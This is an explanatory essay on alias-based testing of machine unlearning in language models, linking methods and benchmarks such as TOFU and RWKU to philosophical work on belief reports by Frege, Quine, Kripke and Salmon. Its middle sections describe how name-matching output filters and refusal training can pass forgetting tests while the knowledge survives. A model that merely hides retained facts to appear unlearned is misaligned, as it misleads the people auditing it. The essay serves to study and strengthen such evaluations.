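# Testing whether an unlearned fact survives under another name for the same thing

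## What unlearning does, and why other names matter

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen information but keeps its other abilities. One way to check whether the change worked is to ask for the information again using another name for the same person or thing.

David Guetta is a French DJ who has also released music as Jack Back. Engineers might take a model that correctly answers "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation and train it to forget that fact. Afterwards, it answers the same question by saying that it doesn't know or by naming some other job. If it still answers "DJ" when asked what Jack Back does for a living, the model still has the fact, and the training only removed the answer to questions containing the words "David Guetta". If the model fails both questions, the engineers have somewhat better grounds for thinking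 that the fact itself is gone. The test is based on a point in logic, which is that Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent flies, even though they are the same man.

The pair of names comes from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on factual questions that used different names for the same subject. None of the models had undergone unlearning, yet Pythia-12B answered "DJ" for David Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back. The test would be worthless on that model because it got the Jack Back question wrong before any unlearning. The story above is therefore hypothetical, and it needs a model that answers both questions correctly before unlearning.

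### How a model holds a fact

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After "David Guetta is a French", a well-trained model gives much of the probability to "DJ" and similar words.

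Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. But a model can also answer a question whose wording never occurred in that text. In such cases, what it has learned is closer to a tendency, spread over many weights, to favour the right word in a range of settings than to an entry in a list of facts. This tendency can fail in some settings. In a preliminary check on Pythia-12B, Nishida and colleagues found that 23.7% of question pairs differing only in the subject's name gave inconsistent results.

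Deleting what a model has learned about David Guetta is hard because the model doesn't store it in a row that can be found and removed, as a database does. Engineers can only change the model's weights and then ask it questions to see what changed.

### Why anyone wants it

The most common reason for unlearning is privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its counterpart in California, which let people ask for their data to be deleted. Another reason is copyright, since models can reproduce text from books such as the *Harry Potter* series. The third is safety, because a model that helps biologists troubleshoot experiments might also help someone build a biological weapon.

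A developer could honour all such requests by deleting the material and retraining the model from scratch, but doing this for each request is far too expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, but it may be worth very little to the person who made the request if a maiden name or nickname still brings back the same information.

### The standard of success

The usual definition of unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Unlearning succeeds, on this definition, if the changed model behaves like a model trained on the retain set alone. Researchers call that second model the retrained model or the retain model.

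This standard is demanding, and slightly odd for the present purpose, because it concerns documents, while an unlearning request usually concerns a fact. Suppose the forget set holds every page that calls David Guetta a DJ, and the retain set still holds one page that says the same of his alias, Jack Back. A retrained model might well answer the Jack Back question correctly, and an unlearned model that did the same would meet the standard. A right answer under the alias counts against an unlearning method only if the forget set was meant to cover the fact under every name. Such a forget set is hard to build for real people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding every training passage behind one piece of knowledge to searching for a needle in a haystack.

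Requests also differ in scope. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing specific facts from removing everything a model has learned about a person or thing. A request to remove Guetta's occupation is of the first kind. Most of the well-known tests are about removing everything about a person, which is harder because nobody can list it all in advance.

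### The main methods

The oldest approach runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. On its own it tends to wreck the model, so engineers usually add a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the combined objective, called gradient difference, as a quantity to minimise:

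$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set. For any set $S$ of questions $q$ with answers $a$, the loss is the average

$$L(S, w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,a)\in S}\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} -\log p_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $|a|$ is the number of tokens in it, and $p_w$ is the probability the model gives to that token after the question and the earlier part of the answer.

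If "DJ" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the question about David Guetta, the loss on that example is about 0.1. The loss rises to about 6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand, and to about 20.7 at one in a billion. It has no upper limit, so the forget term always rewards lowering the probability further. Zhang and colleagues blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model changes so much that it produces gibberish. Maini and colleagues used a closely related method on one model, which then answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that turned into "running running running".

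More important here, the question $q$ contains the name, so the forget term lowers the probability of "DJ" after text that includes "David Guetta". The formula has no term for "Jack Back" unless the forget set includes that name. The effect may still spread to it, because the model may use the same weights for both names, but it may not. If the retain set contains a sentence about Jack Back, the second term protects the answer.

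Negative preference optimization (NPO) is meant to fix the collapse. Let $r$ be the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push on each example by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets about 2% of the original push. The name in the question has the same role as before.

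Refusal training instead teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" or some variant. The model becomes less likely to say the old answer, but that answer does not necessarily become improbable. Ma and colleagues tested one such method on a Llama 2 model. The overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.01, but the length-adjusted probability of the correct answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.35. Gradient ascent reduced that probability to below 0.001. These results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that refusal training works by making refusals more likely "rather than truly forgetting the target entity".

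In-context unlearning doesn't change the model's weights. The developer puts an instruction before every user's question, telling the model to behave as if it had never heard of the target. Anyone who runs the model without the instruction can still access the knowledge. The method can suppress answers very effectively when the model follows instructions well. When Jin and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score on plain questions about the target fell from 76.4 to 1.9, lower than with any method that changed the weights. On the smaller Phi-3, it fell only from 47.4 to 34.6.

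Other methods replace the target's name in the training text or redirect the concept inside the model, and some aim at the person more directly than these four.

### What a single name cannot show

The canonical name is the name a benchmark uses by default for its target, typically the title of the person's Wikipedia article. Two models could both know Guetta's occupation under his canonical name and another name before unlearning. Unlearning might then remove the fact from one model but only block the answer in the other when the canonical name appears.

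| Question | Before unlearning | Fact gone | Canonical name blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is David Guetta's occupation? | DJ | no correct answer | no correct answer |
| What is Jack Back's occupation? | DJ | no correct answer | DJ |

Both models get the same score for forgetting on a benchmark that contains only questions like the one in the top row. Adding more such questions or rewording them does not help if every question still contains the name. The right-hand column shows surface-form unlearning, which works only for the wording or name it was trained on.

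Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, deliberately built something close to the right-hand model. They added an output filter to a model that had learned all of TOFU's invented authors, and left its weights unchanged. *GUARD* (2025) describes this kind of filter as checking a finished response and replacing it with a stock phrase if it contains forbidden content. The simplest version only matched the author's name against the names to be forgotten. It withheld between 92% and 100% of the answers in the forget sets and let through every correct answer in the retain sets. By that measure, string matching achieved nearly perfect unlearning, even though the model still had all the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

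Thaker and colleagues concede that the filter would fail TOFU's stricter statistical test, which compares the unlearned model's probabilities with those of a retain model. TOFU can therefore catch crude filters, but the test doesn't detect surface-form unlearning in general, because it uses the same questions with the same names. A model would pass if its weights had changed so that it imitated the retain model whenever the canonical name appeared, but not otherwise.

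### TOFU, RWKU and what followed

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for this kind of testing. TOFU, released that January, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs, and anyone can build a true retain model for comparison by leaving the authors to be forgotten out of the training data. The benchmark also tests whether the model still answers correctly about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and the wider world. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried made the model forget well without badly damaging its performance on other questions.

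Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies and instructed it to put the author's full name in every question. The template has a field for a name but none for an alias. They warned that an unlearning method might alter a model's outputs only "around a particular query" and so give a false promise. TOFU guards against part of this by scoring reworded answers, but it doesn't change the names in the questions. TOFU still became the standard, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models.

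RWKU uses 200 very famous real people because many models already hold facts about them. It supplies no forget set, so whoever runs it must produce one, for instance by having the model write about the target. Of its 13,131 probes (questions that test whether the model can still produce a fact), 6,984 use one of nine techniques for drawing out the answer. Another 11,379 probes check neighbouring knowledge. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

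One of the nine ways, "synonym manipulation", allows aliases, but the example Jin and colleagues print for it asks for the nom de plume of "the mastermind behind 'The Stand'", a description that identifies King by a fact about him. King's pseudonym, Richard Bachman, appears in their examples as an answer the model should lose, not as another way of asking about King. Maharjan and Liu (2026) write in *ShadowBench* that TOFU, RWKU and similar benchmarks judge success almost exclusively by questions that name the target. That seems right for TOFU but is too strong for RWKU, since some of its probes leave the name out. However, RWKU does not isolate the effect of changing only the name.

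The same habit affects how researchers make forget sets. Ma and colleagues had a model generate questions about a target for use in unlearning, then kept only those that contained the target's name. If training and test both use the same name, a method can do well by training the model to react to that name.

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of content and questions. *LUME* added short novels and biographies containing personal data. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) elicit what a model knows about a target before unlearning, then use it to generate alias probes and multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes prompts that use only nicknames, stage names and other aliases, with the stated aim of catching methods that only suppress the canonical name. *Leak-Resistant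 Unlearning* (2026) uses both multi-hop questions and attempts to recover the lost knowledge, and warns that low accuracy on direct questions does not by itself mean that unlearning succeeded. Maharjan and Liu (November 2026) remove the name altogether and ask the model to match one fact about an unnamed person with another.

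## Why co-referring names cannot always be swapped in belief reports

The argument behind the alias test comes from the philosophy of language. It treats the Superman stories as fact, and concerns Lois Lane before she learns that Clark Kent, her colleague at a newspaper, is Superman:

1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman flies.
3. Therefore, Lois believes that Clark Kent flies.

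Both premises are true, yet the conclusion looks false. The same can happen with any pair of co-referring names, which are two names for one and the same person or thing. With $a$ and $b$ as the names, $S$ as the believer and $F$ as any property, the general form is:

1. $a = b$.
2. $S$ believes that $a$ is $F$.
3. Therefore, $S$ believes that $b$ is $F$.

The step to the conclusion is a substitution, which replaces a name in a sentence with a co-referring name and leaves the rest unchanged. The step is valid if we leave out Lois's beliefs. If Superman is Clark Kent and Superman flies, then Clark Kent flies, regardless of what anyone believes. So the problem seems to come from putting the names in a belief report, a sentence that states what someone believes or knows.

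### Where substitution works and where it fails

The American philosopher W. V. Quine used the names "Cicero" and "Tully" as an example. "Tully" is an old English name for the Roman orator Marcus Tullius Cicero, who denounced the senator Catiline for plotting against the republic. If Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline, then Crassus heard Cicero denounce Catiline, even if Crassus never came across the name "Tully". Quine (1943) explained in *Notes on Existence and Necessity* that the sentence describes a relation between three men that holds whatever anyone calls them. Since Cicero and Tully are the same man, anything true of the man Cicero is true of the man Tully.

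Suppose Philip learned at school that Cicero denounced Catiline but has never heard the name "Tully". "Philip is unaware that Tully denounced Catiline" is true, but it becomes false if "Cicero" replaces "Tully". Quine concluded that the name doesn't simply pick out the man here, since the truth of the sentence also depends on which name the speaker uses. He later called such contexts referentially opaque, as opposed to transparent contexts, where swapping names for the same thing cannot turn a truth into a falsehood. The phrases he lists as creating opaque contexts include "believes that", "doubts that" and "knows that". "Knows that" matters most for unlearning, because a developer who reports a success is usually claiming that the model no longer knows something.

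Quotation, like a belief report, can create an opaque context. "'Cicero' contains six letters" is true and "'Tully' contains six letters" is false, because both sentences are about the names rather than the man. A subtler case involves the painter Barbarelli, who was nicknamed Giorgione, roughly "big George". "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but the sentence becomes false if "Barbarelli" replaces "Giorgione". Quine rewrote the true sentence as "Giorgione was called 'Giorgione' because of his size". In this version, "Barbarelli" can replace the first "Giorgione" and the sentence stays true, but it can't replace the one in quotation marks. A single sentence can therefore contain both a transparent and an opaque place.

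Descriptions, like names, cannot always be swapped in belief reports. Philip may believe that Tegucigalpa is in Nicaragua. Tegucigalpa is the capital of Honduras, but it would be unfair to report that Philip believes the capital of Honduras is in Nicaragua.

### From what Lois accepts to what she believes

We infer that Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies from how she reacts to sentences, since nobody can inspect her beliefs directly. This inference needs a principle that connects her reactions to her beliefs. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, stated the one that people normally use without noticing. If a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to a sentence after thinking about it, and uses its words in the ordinary way, then she believes what the sentence expresses. He called this the disquotational principle because it removes the quotation marks. From Lois's assent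 to "Superman flies", we conclude that Lois believes that Superman flies.

A strengthened version also works in the other direction. If a speaker isn't reticent and has no tendency to assent to a sentence, she lacks the belief it expresses. The condition about reticence is needed because people sometimes keep their beliefs to themselves out of shyness or a wish for secrecy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses these principles to show what goes wrong if substitution is valid in belief reports. Lois assents to "Superman flies" and to "Clark Kent does not fly", so by the simple principle she believes both. If we may swap the names, she also believes that Clark Kent flies, so her beliefs contradict each other. But she is missing a piece of information that careful thinking could not supply, and has not made a mistake in logic.

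The strengthened principle creates a worse problem. Lois refuses to assent to "Clark Kent flies", so by this principle she doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies. But she believes that Superman flies, so by substitution she does believe that Clark Kent flies. We now contradict ourselves in describing her beliefs. Most philosophers have taken this as a good reason to give up substitution in belief reports.

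### Ralph's two views of Ortcutt

Giving it up entirely has a cost, as Quine (1956) illustrated in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. In his example, a man called Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach. Unknown to Ralph, they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

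It is awkward to say that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, because Ralph would sincerely deny it. We could say only that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man seen at the beach is one. These reports are consistent only because they are opaque, and an opaque report doesn't connect Ralph with Ortcutt himself. People need reports that do. Nearly everyone believes that there are spies, whereas "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" gives us information about Ralph and a particular man.

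Quine therefore distinguished two kinds of report, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. A *de dicto* report, such as "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy", relates Ralph to a complete proposition (what a whole sentence expresses) and is opaque. A *de re* (about a thing) report, such as "Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy", relates Ralph to a man and a property, and it stays true whatever name we use for Ortcutt. In the Roman case, Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. But if Tom believes, of Cicero, that he denounced Catiline, then he believes it of Tully too.

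Ralph also believes that the man at the beach is not a spy, and the man at the beach is Ortcutt. So Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy, and also believes, of Ortcutt, that he isn't. Quine accepted both reports but denied that they make Ralph irrational, because it doesn't follow that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is both a spy and not a spy.

The weak point is the step from a *de dicto* belief to a *de re* one, which Quine called exportation and took to be generally valid. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are exactly the same height. He will then believe that the shortest spy is a spy. By exportation, there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, although he has nobody in mind. David Kaplan's *Quantifying In* (1969) allows the step only when the believer's name or description has the right kind of connection to the person, for example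 because he has met the person or heard about him from others. This keeps *de re* reports usable but makes them a matter of degree, since such connections can be stronger or weaker. Test questions that use descriptions can run into the same problem, because a model that says the most famous French DJ is a DJ has shown no knowledge of David Guetta.

### Frege: the name stands for a way of thinking

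Quine's distinction sorts belief reports into kinds but doesn't explain why a name should behave differently after "believes that". The German logician Gottlob Frege had proposed an explanation in 1892. He held that a name has both a reference, the thing it names, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, because people gave the names based on different appearances, and astronomers had to discover that both belonged to one planet.

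On Frege's account, "Superman" refers to the man in an ordinary sentence, but after "Lois believes that" it refers to its usual sense. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, so they don't refer to the same thing in reports of what Lois believes. The argument about Lois is therefore not, on this account, a counterexample to substituting co-referring names.

One common complaint concerns pronouns. In "Superman is on the roof, and Lois believes that he flies", "he" seems to get its reference from the earlier "Superman", which refers to a man and not to a sense. Fregeans can answer this fairly easily by letting the name keep its ordinary reference everywhere and saying that "believes" is also sensitive to the name's sense, much as "so-called" in the Giorgione sentence is sensitive to the word before it.

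The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the words "I" and "you" cause more trouble. If a physicist called Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve the problem", he may well be right. But the sense of "I", if it has one, is presumably Smith's way of thinking about himself, and Alice doesn't think of him in that way. A similar problem arises when many people believe that Bob Smith will solve the problem but each thinks of him differently, since the speaker can't be expected to capture all these ways of thinking. The Fregean reply is that the believer's way of thinking only has to be suitably similar to the one that goes with the speaker's words. That might work, but it depends largely on what counts as suitable.

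### Salmon: Lois does believe it

Nathan Salmon argues the opposite in *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), claiming that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. On this view, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" express the same proposition, so anyone who believes that Superman flies, including Lois, also believes that Clark Kent flies.

What explains the strong impression that she doesn't? Salmon's answer is that a person always believes a proposition under some guise, a way in which she takes it in. Lois believes the proposition under the guise that goes with "Superman flies", and fails to recognise it under the guise that goes with "Clark Kent flies". In symbols, with $p$ for the proposition and $g$ for a guise:

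$$S \text{ believes } p \iff \exists g\; \mathrm{BEL}(S, p, g)$$

A belief report is true if the person holds the belief under at least one guise. A speaker who says "Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies" is therefore saying something false, but it is useful because the listener infers that Lois would reject the words "Clark Kent flies".

An example from Mark Richard gives this view some support. A man talking to a woman on the phone looks out of his window and sees a woman in a phone booth with a runaway steamroller heading towards her. He doesn't realise that she is the woman he is talking to, so he waves to warn her but doesn't mention the danger on the phone. She sees him waving and remarks that the man watching her believes she is in danger. If he repeats her remark to her as "The man watching you believes you are in danger", he is surely right. Since he is the man watching her,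 it seems to follow that "I believe you are in danger" would also be true if he said it over the phone, even though he would sincerely deny it. Richard took this as proof that our judgements about such sentences can be wrong, as Salmon's view requires.

Still, the view implies that many ordinary judgements about belief are mistaken. Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, use an example from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*, in which Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward Tudor, who is dressed in rags, and doesn't bow to him. A reader would naturally explain this by saying of Edward, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood." But Miles did believe that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, so on Salmon's view the explanation is false, and it is odd that a false statement should explain Miles's behaviour so well. A defender of Salmon can reply that speakers often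 confuse what a sentence means with what its use suggests. For example, "She went to hospital and fell ill" suggests that she fell ill afterwards, and listeners may call it wrong if she fell ill first, although the words state only that both things happened. This example shows that people make such mistakes, but it doesn't show that everyone who explains Miles's behaviour this way is making one.

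### Crimmins and Perry: the speaker leaves something out

Crimmins and Perry agree with Salmon that a name contributes only its bearer, but they also want the reader of Twain to be right. They propose that the reader's report is also about a notion, which the reader never mentions. A person who has beliefs about an individual has at least one notion of that individual, a particular thing in the person's mind that all those beliefs share. Miles has two notions of Edward. One is years old and is associated with princes and palaces, and the other dates from the day he saw a ragged boy facing an angry mob. When the reader says of Edward that Miles did not believe he was of royal blood, the reader is tacitly talking about the newer notion.

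Speakers often leave things out in this way. Someone who says "It's raining" means it is raining in some place, though no word refers to a place. Changing one word can also change the part left out. Suppose someone in Palo Alto is on the phone to a friend in London, where it is evening. If the caller said "It's exactly 11 A.M.", that would be about the time in Palo Alto, while "It's exactly 8 P.M." would be about the time in London. Similarly, saying "Edward Tudor" instead of "he" can change which of Miles's notions the speaker has in mind, even though both refer to the same boy.

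A report that a person $a$ believes a proposition $p$ at time $t$ then comes to this:

$$\exists b\,\Big[B(a,b,t)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{Content}(b,t)=p\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_i \mathrm{Responsible}(n_i,r_i,b)\Big]$$

In words, $a$ has some belief $b$ at that time, its content is $p$, and the notions $n_1, n_2, \ldots$ that the speaker has in mind fill the roles $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ in that belief. For example, the roles in the belief that Yvain struck Kay are the striker and the person struck. Without the final clause, any belief with the right content would make the report true, which is close to Salmon's view.

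Crimmins and Perry can also explain the phone booth case. "I believe you are in danger" directs attention to the notion connected with the man's use of "you" on the phone, and none of his beliefs about danger contains that notion. The phrase "the man watching you" directs attention to the notion he formed by looking out of the window. His repetition of her remark is therefore true even though "I believe you are in danger" is false, so Richard's proof fails.

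They leave open what a notion is. It could be a word in an inner language, something like a file folder, or the process behind a disposition to show a certain pattern of neural activity. The account can therefore apply to a system that stores what it has learned as a tendency spread over many weights.

Crimmins and Perry's account may seem implausible because it has speakers referring to things in other people's minds that they know nothing about and that sometimes don't exist. Suppose a blind man is facing a distant building, and a passer-by who doesn't know he is blind says the man believes that building is far away. The passer-by is trying to talk about a notion the man formed by seeing the building, but there is no such notion. The remark therefore seems neither true nor false, yet most people would deny it. Crimmins and Perry answer that the person who denies it is talking about a condition,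 that of being a notion formed by seeing the building, and that the denial is true because nothing in the man's mind meets the condition. They also accept a considerable drawback of their account, which is that the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, so there can be no simple logic of belief sentences. Even the inference from "$A$ believes that $S$" to "$A$ believes that $S$" can fail if the context changes in between.

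### Kripke's puzzle

These accounts all start from the failure of substitution. Kripke questioned whether substitution causes the problem, because he could produce the same problem without it.

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a distant city called "Londres" and says, sincerely, "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbours without translating anything. He learns to call the place "London" and assents to "London is not pretty". He never realises that this is the city he heard about in France, and he still stands by what he said in French.

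The French version of the disquotational principle, plus ordinary translation, implies that Pierre believes that London is pretty, while the English version implies that he believes that London is not pretty. Like Lois, he ends up with contradictory beliefs, even though he may be a brilliant logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Here the contradiction arises without swapping one name for another within a belief report.

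None of the ways out is attractive. We could say that Pierre never believed that London was pretty. But while he lived in France he was just like every other French person who had heard the same stories, so we couldn't say what any of them believed until we saw where they moved. We could say that he has changed his mind, but he insists that he hasn't, and he hasn't given up any of his opinions. Or we could deny that he believes London is not pretty, but he says the same things as his neighbours, for the same reasons.

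Against this last option, Kripke imagined an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and everything he learned in France. Pierre would then be just like his neighbours, and we would have to grant that he believes London is not pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories surely can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had it before the shock. Similarly, if unlearning removes what a model can produce under one name, whatever it still produces under another name was presumably there already.

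The puzzle also arises without translation, and with only one name. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". In a different circle he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, so he assumes this is a different man with the same name and also assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact, the pianist and the prime minister were the same man.

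Kripke even found an argument for substitution. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". If a Hebrew belief report containing "Ashkenaz" is true, its English translation with "Germany" should be true, and so should the translation of that back into Hebrew with "Germaniah". Ordinary translation has then replaced one name with the other, and the report is still true. Kripke concluded that our normal ways of reporting beliefs may break down in such cases, and that it would be foolish to draw any conclusion about substitution from these cases. His doubts concerned names, and he agreed that swapping descriptions can make a true belief report false.

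Several replies fault the disquotational principle. Crimmins and Perry reject it because it assumes that a belief sentence is simply true or false. For them, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a conversation about the stories he heard in France and false in one about his new home. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, also faults the principle, arguing that assent isn't our only basis for saying what someone believes. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues more radically that Pierre's assent doesn't justify ascribing either belief to him, and that there is some reason to think he has neither. These replies weaken the puzzle, but they also weaken any method that infers what someone knows from their answers alone, including the alias test.

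### Saul: failures where nobody believes anything

Jennifer Saul's *Substitution and Simple Sentences* (1997) raises a different doubt. Her best-known example, "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out", seems true as a description of a familiar scene. With the two names swapped, it seems false, or at least seems to describe a different scene. But the sentence doesn't report anyone's beliefs, and it contains neither "believes" nor "that". By Quine's reasoning about Crassus and Cicero, swapping the names should not change whether it is true.

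If the feeling that swapping names changes a sentence's truth is enough to show that belief reports are opaque, it should also show that the sentence about the phone booth is opaque. Few philosophers want to say that. The alternative is that such feelings are unreliable, which helps Salmon, because his opponents depend on them when they say that Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies. A defender of opacity can reply that "Superman" in the phone booth sentence is really about the man in his costume, so the two names pick out different things. That is plausible for the phone booth, but a similar explanation would be strained if applied to every pair of names.

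An artist's alias may be associated only with the work published under it. Many people would say that Richard Bachman didn't write *The Shining*, although Stephen King, who used that name, did. A model that answers no to "Did Richard Bachman write *The Shining*?" may still know that King wrote the book and that Bachman was his pen name. A question about his date of birth avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on which name he wrote under.

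### From the logic to the test

The alias test uses one transparent sentence and one opaque one. "Jack Back is a DJ" is transparent. Jack Back is David Guetta, so the sentence is true if and only if "David Guetta is a DJ" is true. The question "What does Jack Back do?" therefore has the same right answer under either name, and a tester can grade both answers with the same answer key without taking a view about belief.

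"The model knows that Jack Back is a DJ" is opaque, at least on Quine's account, so it doesn't follow from "The model knows that David Guetta is a DJ", even though both names refer to the same person. Nor does the denial of either sentence follow from the denial of the other. A developer who has shown that the model fails on "David Guetta" therefore can't infer that it will fail on "Jack Back" without testing that name too.

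Inferring what a model knows from its answers requires something like the disquotational principle, though whether a model has beliefs at all is a further question. The simple version lets us infer knowledge from a right answer, provided the answer wasn't a lucky guess. The strengthened version lets us infer a lack of knowledge from a wrong or missing answer, but only if the speaker isn't reticent. Refusal training makes a model reticent in this sense, since the old answer can remain fairly probable even when the model says "I don't know". A right answer under an alias is therefore better evidence that a fact survived than a refusal is that the fact is gone.

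Quine's distinction also helps to pin down what the developer is claiming. Someone who asks a company to make its model forget his occupation doesn't care which of his names the model connects it with. He wants there to be no *de re* knowledge: the model should not know, of him, that he is a DJ. Let $N(x)$ be the set of names for a person $x$, and let $K(n, F)$ mean that the model knows under the name $n$ that the person is $F$. Leaving aside Kaplan's condition about the right kind of connection, and descriptions, the model has forgotten the fact about $x$ only if

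$$\forall n \in N(x)\;\; \neg K(n, F)$$

One name that brings back the answer is enough to refute this claim, while names that fail to do so can only support it, because there may always be another name that nobody has tried.

Suppose the model answered both questions correctly before unlearning, but afterwards it fails on "David Guetta" and still answers "DJ" for "Jack Back". This result is compatible with all the accounts, but they describe it differently. The table assumes that the model isn't just withholding the answer for "David Guetta" and isn't guessing for "Jack Back".

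| Account | "The model knows that David Guetta is a DJ" | "The model knows that Jack Back is a DJ" |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | false | true |
| Quine, *de dicto* | false | true |
| Quine, *de re* | true | true |
| Salmon | true | true |
| Crimmins and Perry | normally false, depending on the conversation | normally true, depending on the conversation |
| Kripke | no safe verdict | no safe verdict |

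On Frege's view, the model had two pieces of knowledge and the training removed one of them. Salmon would say it had only one and still has it, so it would be false to say that the model no longer knows what David Guetta does. Crimmins and Perry would ask whether the model has one notion of the man or two, and which of them the speaker has in mind. If it has only one, and that notion is still connected with being a DJ, the training may only have stopped the name "David Guetta" from leading to that notion.

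Kripke accepted that one can describe Pierre's situation completely by listing which sentences Pierre assents to and how he learned the names, though he insisted that this doesn't settle what Pierre believes. The same caution limits what a developer can claim about a model, but a tester can still give a solid description by publishing the model's answers under each name.

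## Choosing the fact, the names and the checks before unlearning

Most of the work in an alias test comes before anyone changes the model. The tester has to decide exactly what the model should forget and which other names to use in the questions, then check whether the original model can answer under those names. Without that check, a wrong answer about Jack Back after unlearning could mean that the model forgot the fact or that it could never answer under that name.

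### What the model should forget

A request to make a model unlearn David Guetta is ambiguous. The developer could stop the model from reproducing a particular text about him, such as a page of a biography. She could remove one fact, such as his occupation, regardless of which name a user calls him by. Or she could remove all the model's information about him.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says that most unlearning requests concern specific pieces of text. Copyright is the clearest case. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) studies which documents or passages a developer should use to stop a model from continuing a particular work word for word. A model that no longer recites *The Shining* has met this aim, even if it can still name the book's author and answer questions about him under every name he has used.

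For removing a single fact, such as "Ron is 16 years old", *From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines the target as the content of the statement, however it is worded. It distinguishes the real forget set, the training data that matches the statement, from an ideal set that also covers paraphrases. A sentence that gives Ron's age under a nickname presumably belongs in the ideal set.

*From Domains to Instances* calls this instance-level forgetting, but Maini and colleagues had already used the term for forgetting only the answer to a specific question about a person. Because the label is ambiguous, it is safer to write out the fact and state that the model should forget it under every name.

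A developer whose model looks facts up in an external database can follow that instruction almost literally. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) deletes the entry for a fact along with every entry that states the same fact under an alias. One of its test databases holds the fact only under aliases, to check that the deletion still removes it. The deletion can still miss aliases that aren't on the list. An ordinary language model has no entries to search, so the tester can only prompt it with different names for the same thing.

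Unlearning a whole person means removing all such facts at once. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses Jackie Chan as its example. The model should no longer say that he is a martial artist and actor, that he was born in Hong Kong or that he starred in *Rush Hour*, however the user phrases the question. According to the survey, developers usually collect texts about the person and unlearn those. The survey describes this as much harder than removing isolated texts, partly because facts about one person are connected with facts about others.

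The same result can pass or fail depending on the aim. The table below shows three hypothetical outcomes for Guetta. In all three, the model has stopped reciting the biography.

| What the changed model still does | Aim: stop the recitation | Aim: remove his occupation | Aim: remove him entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "DJ" for Jack Back but not for David Guetta | pass | fail | fail |
| Never says "DJ" under any of his names, but gives his birthplace | pass | pass | fail |
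| Gives no facts about him under any name | forgets too much | forgets too much | pass |

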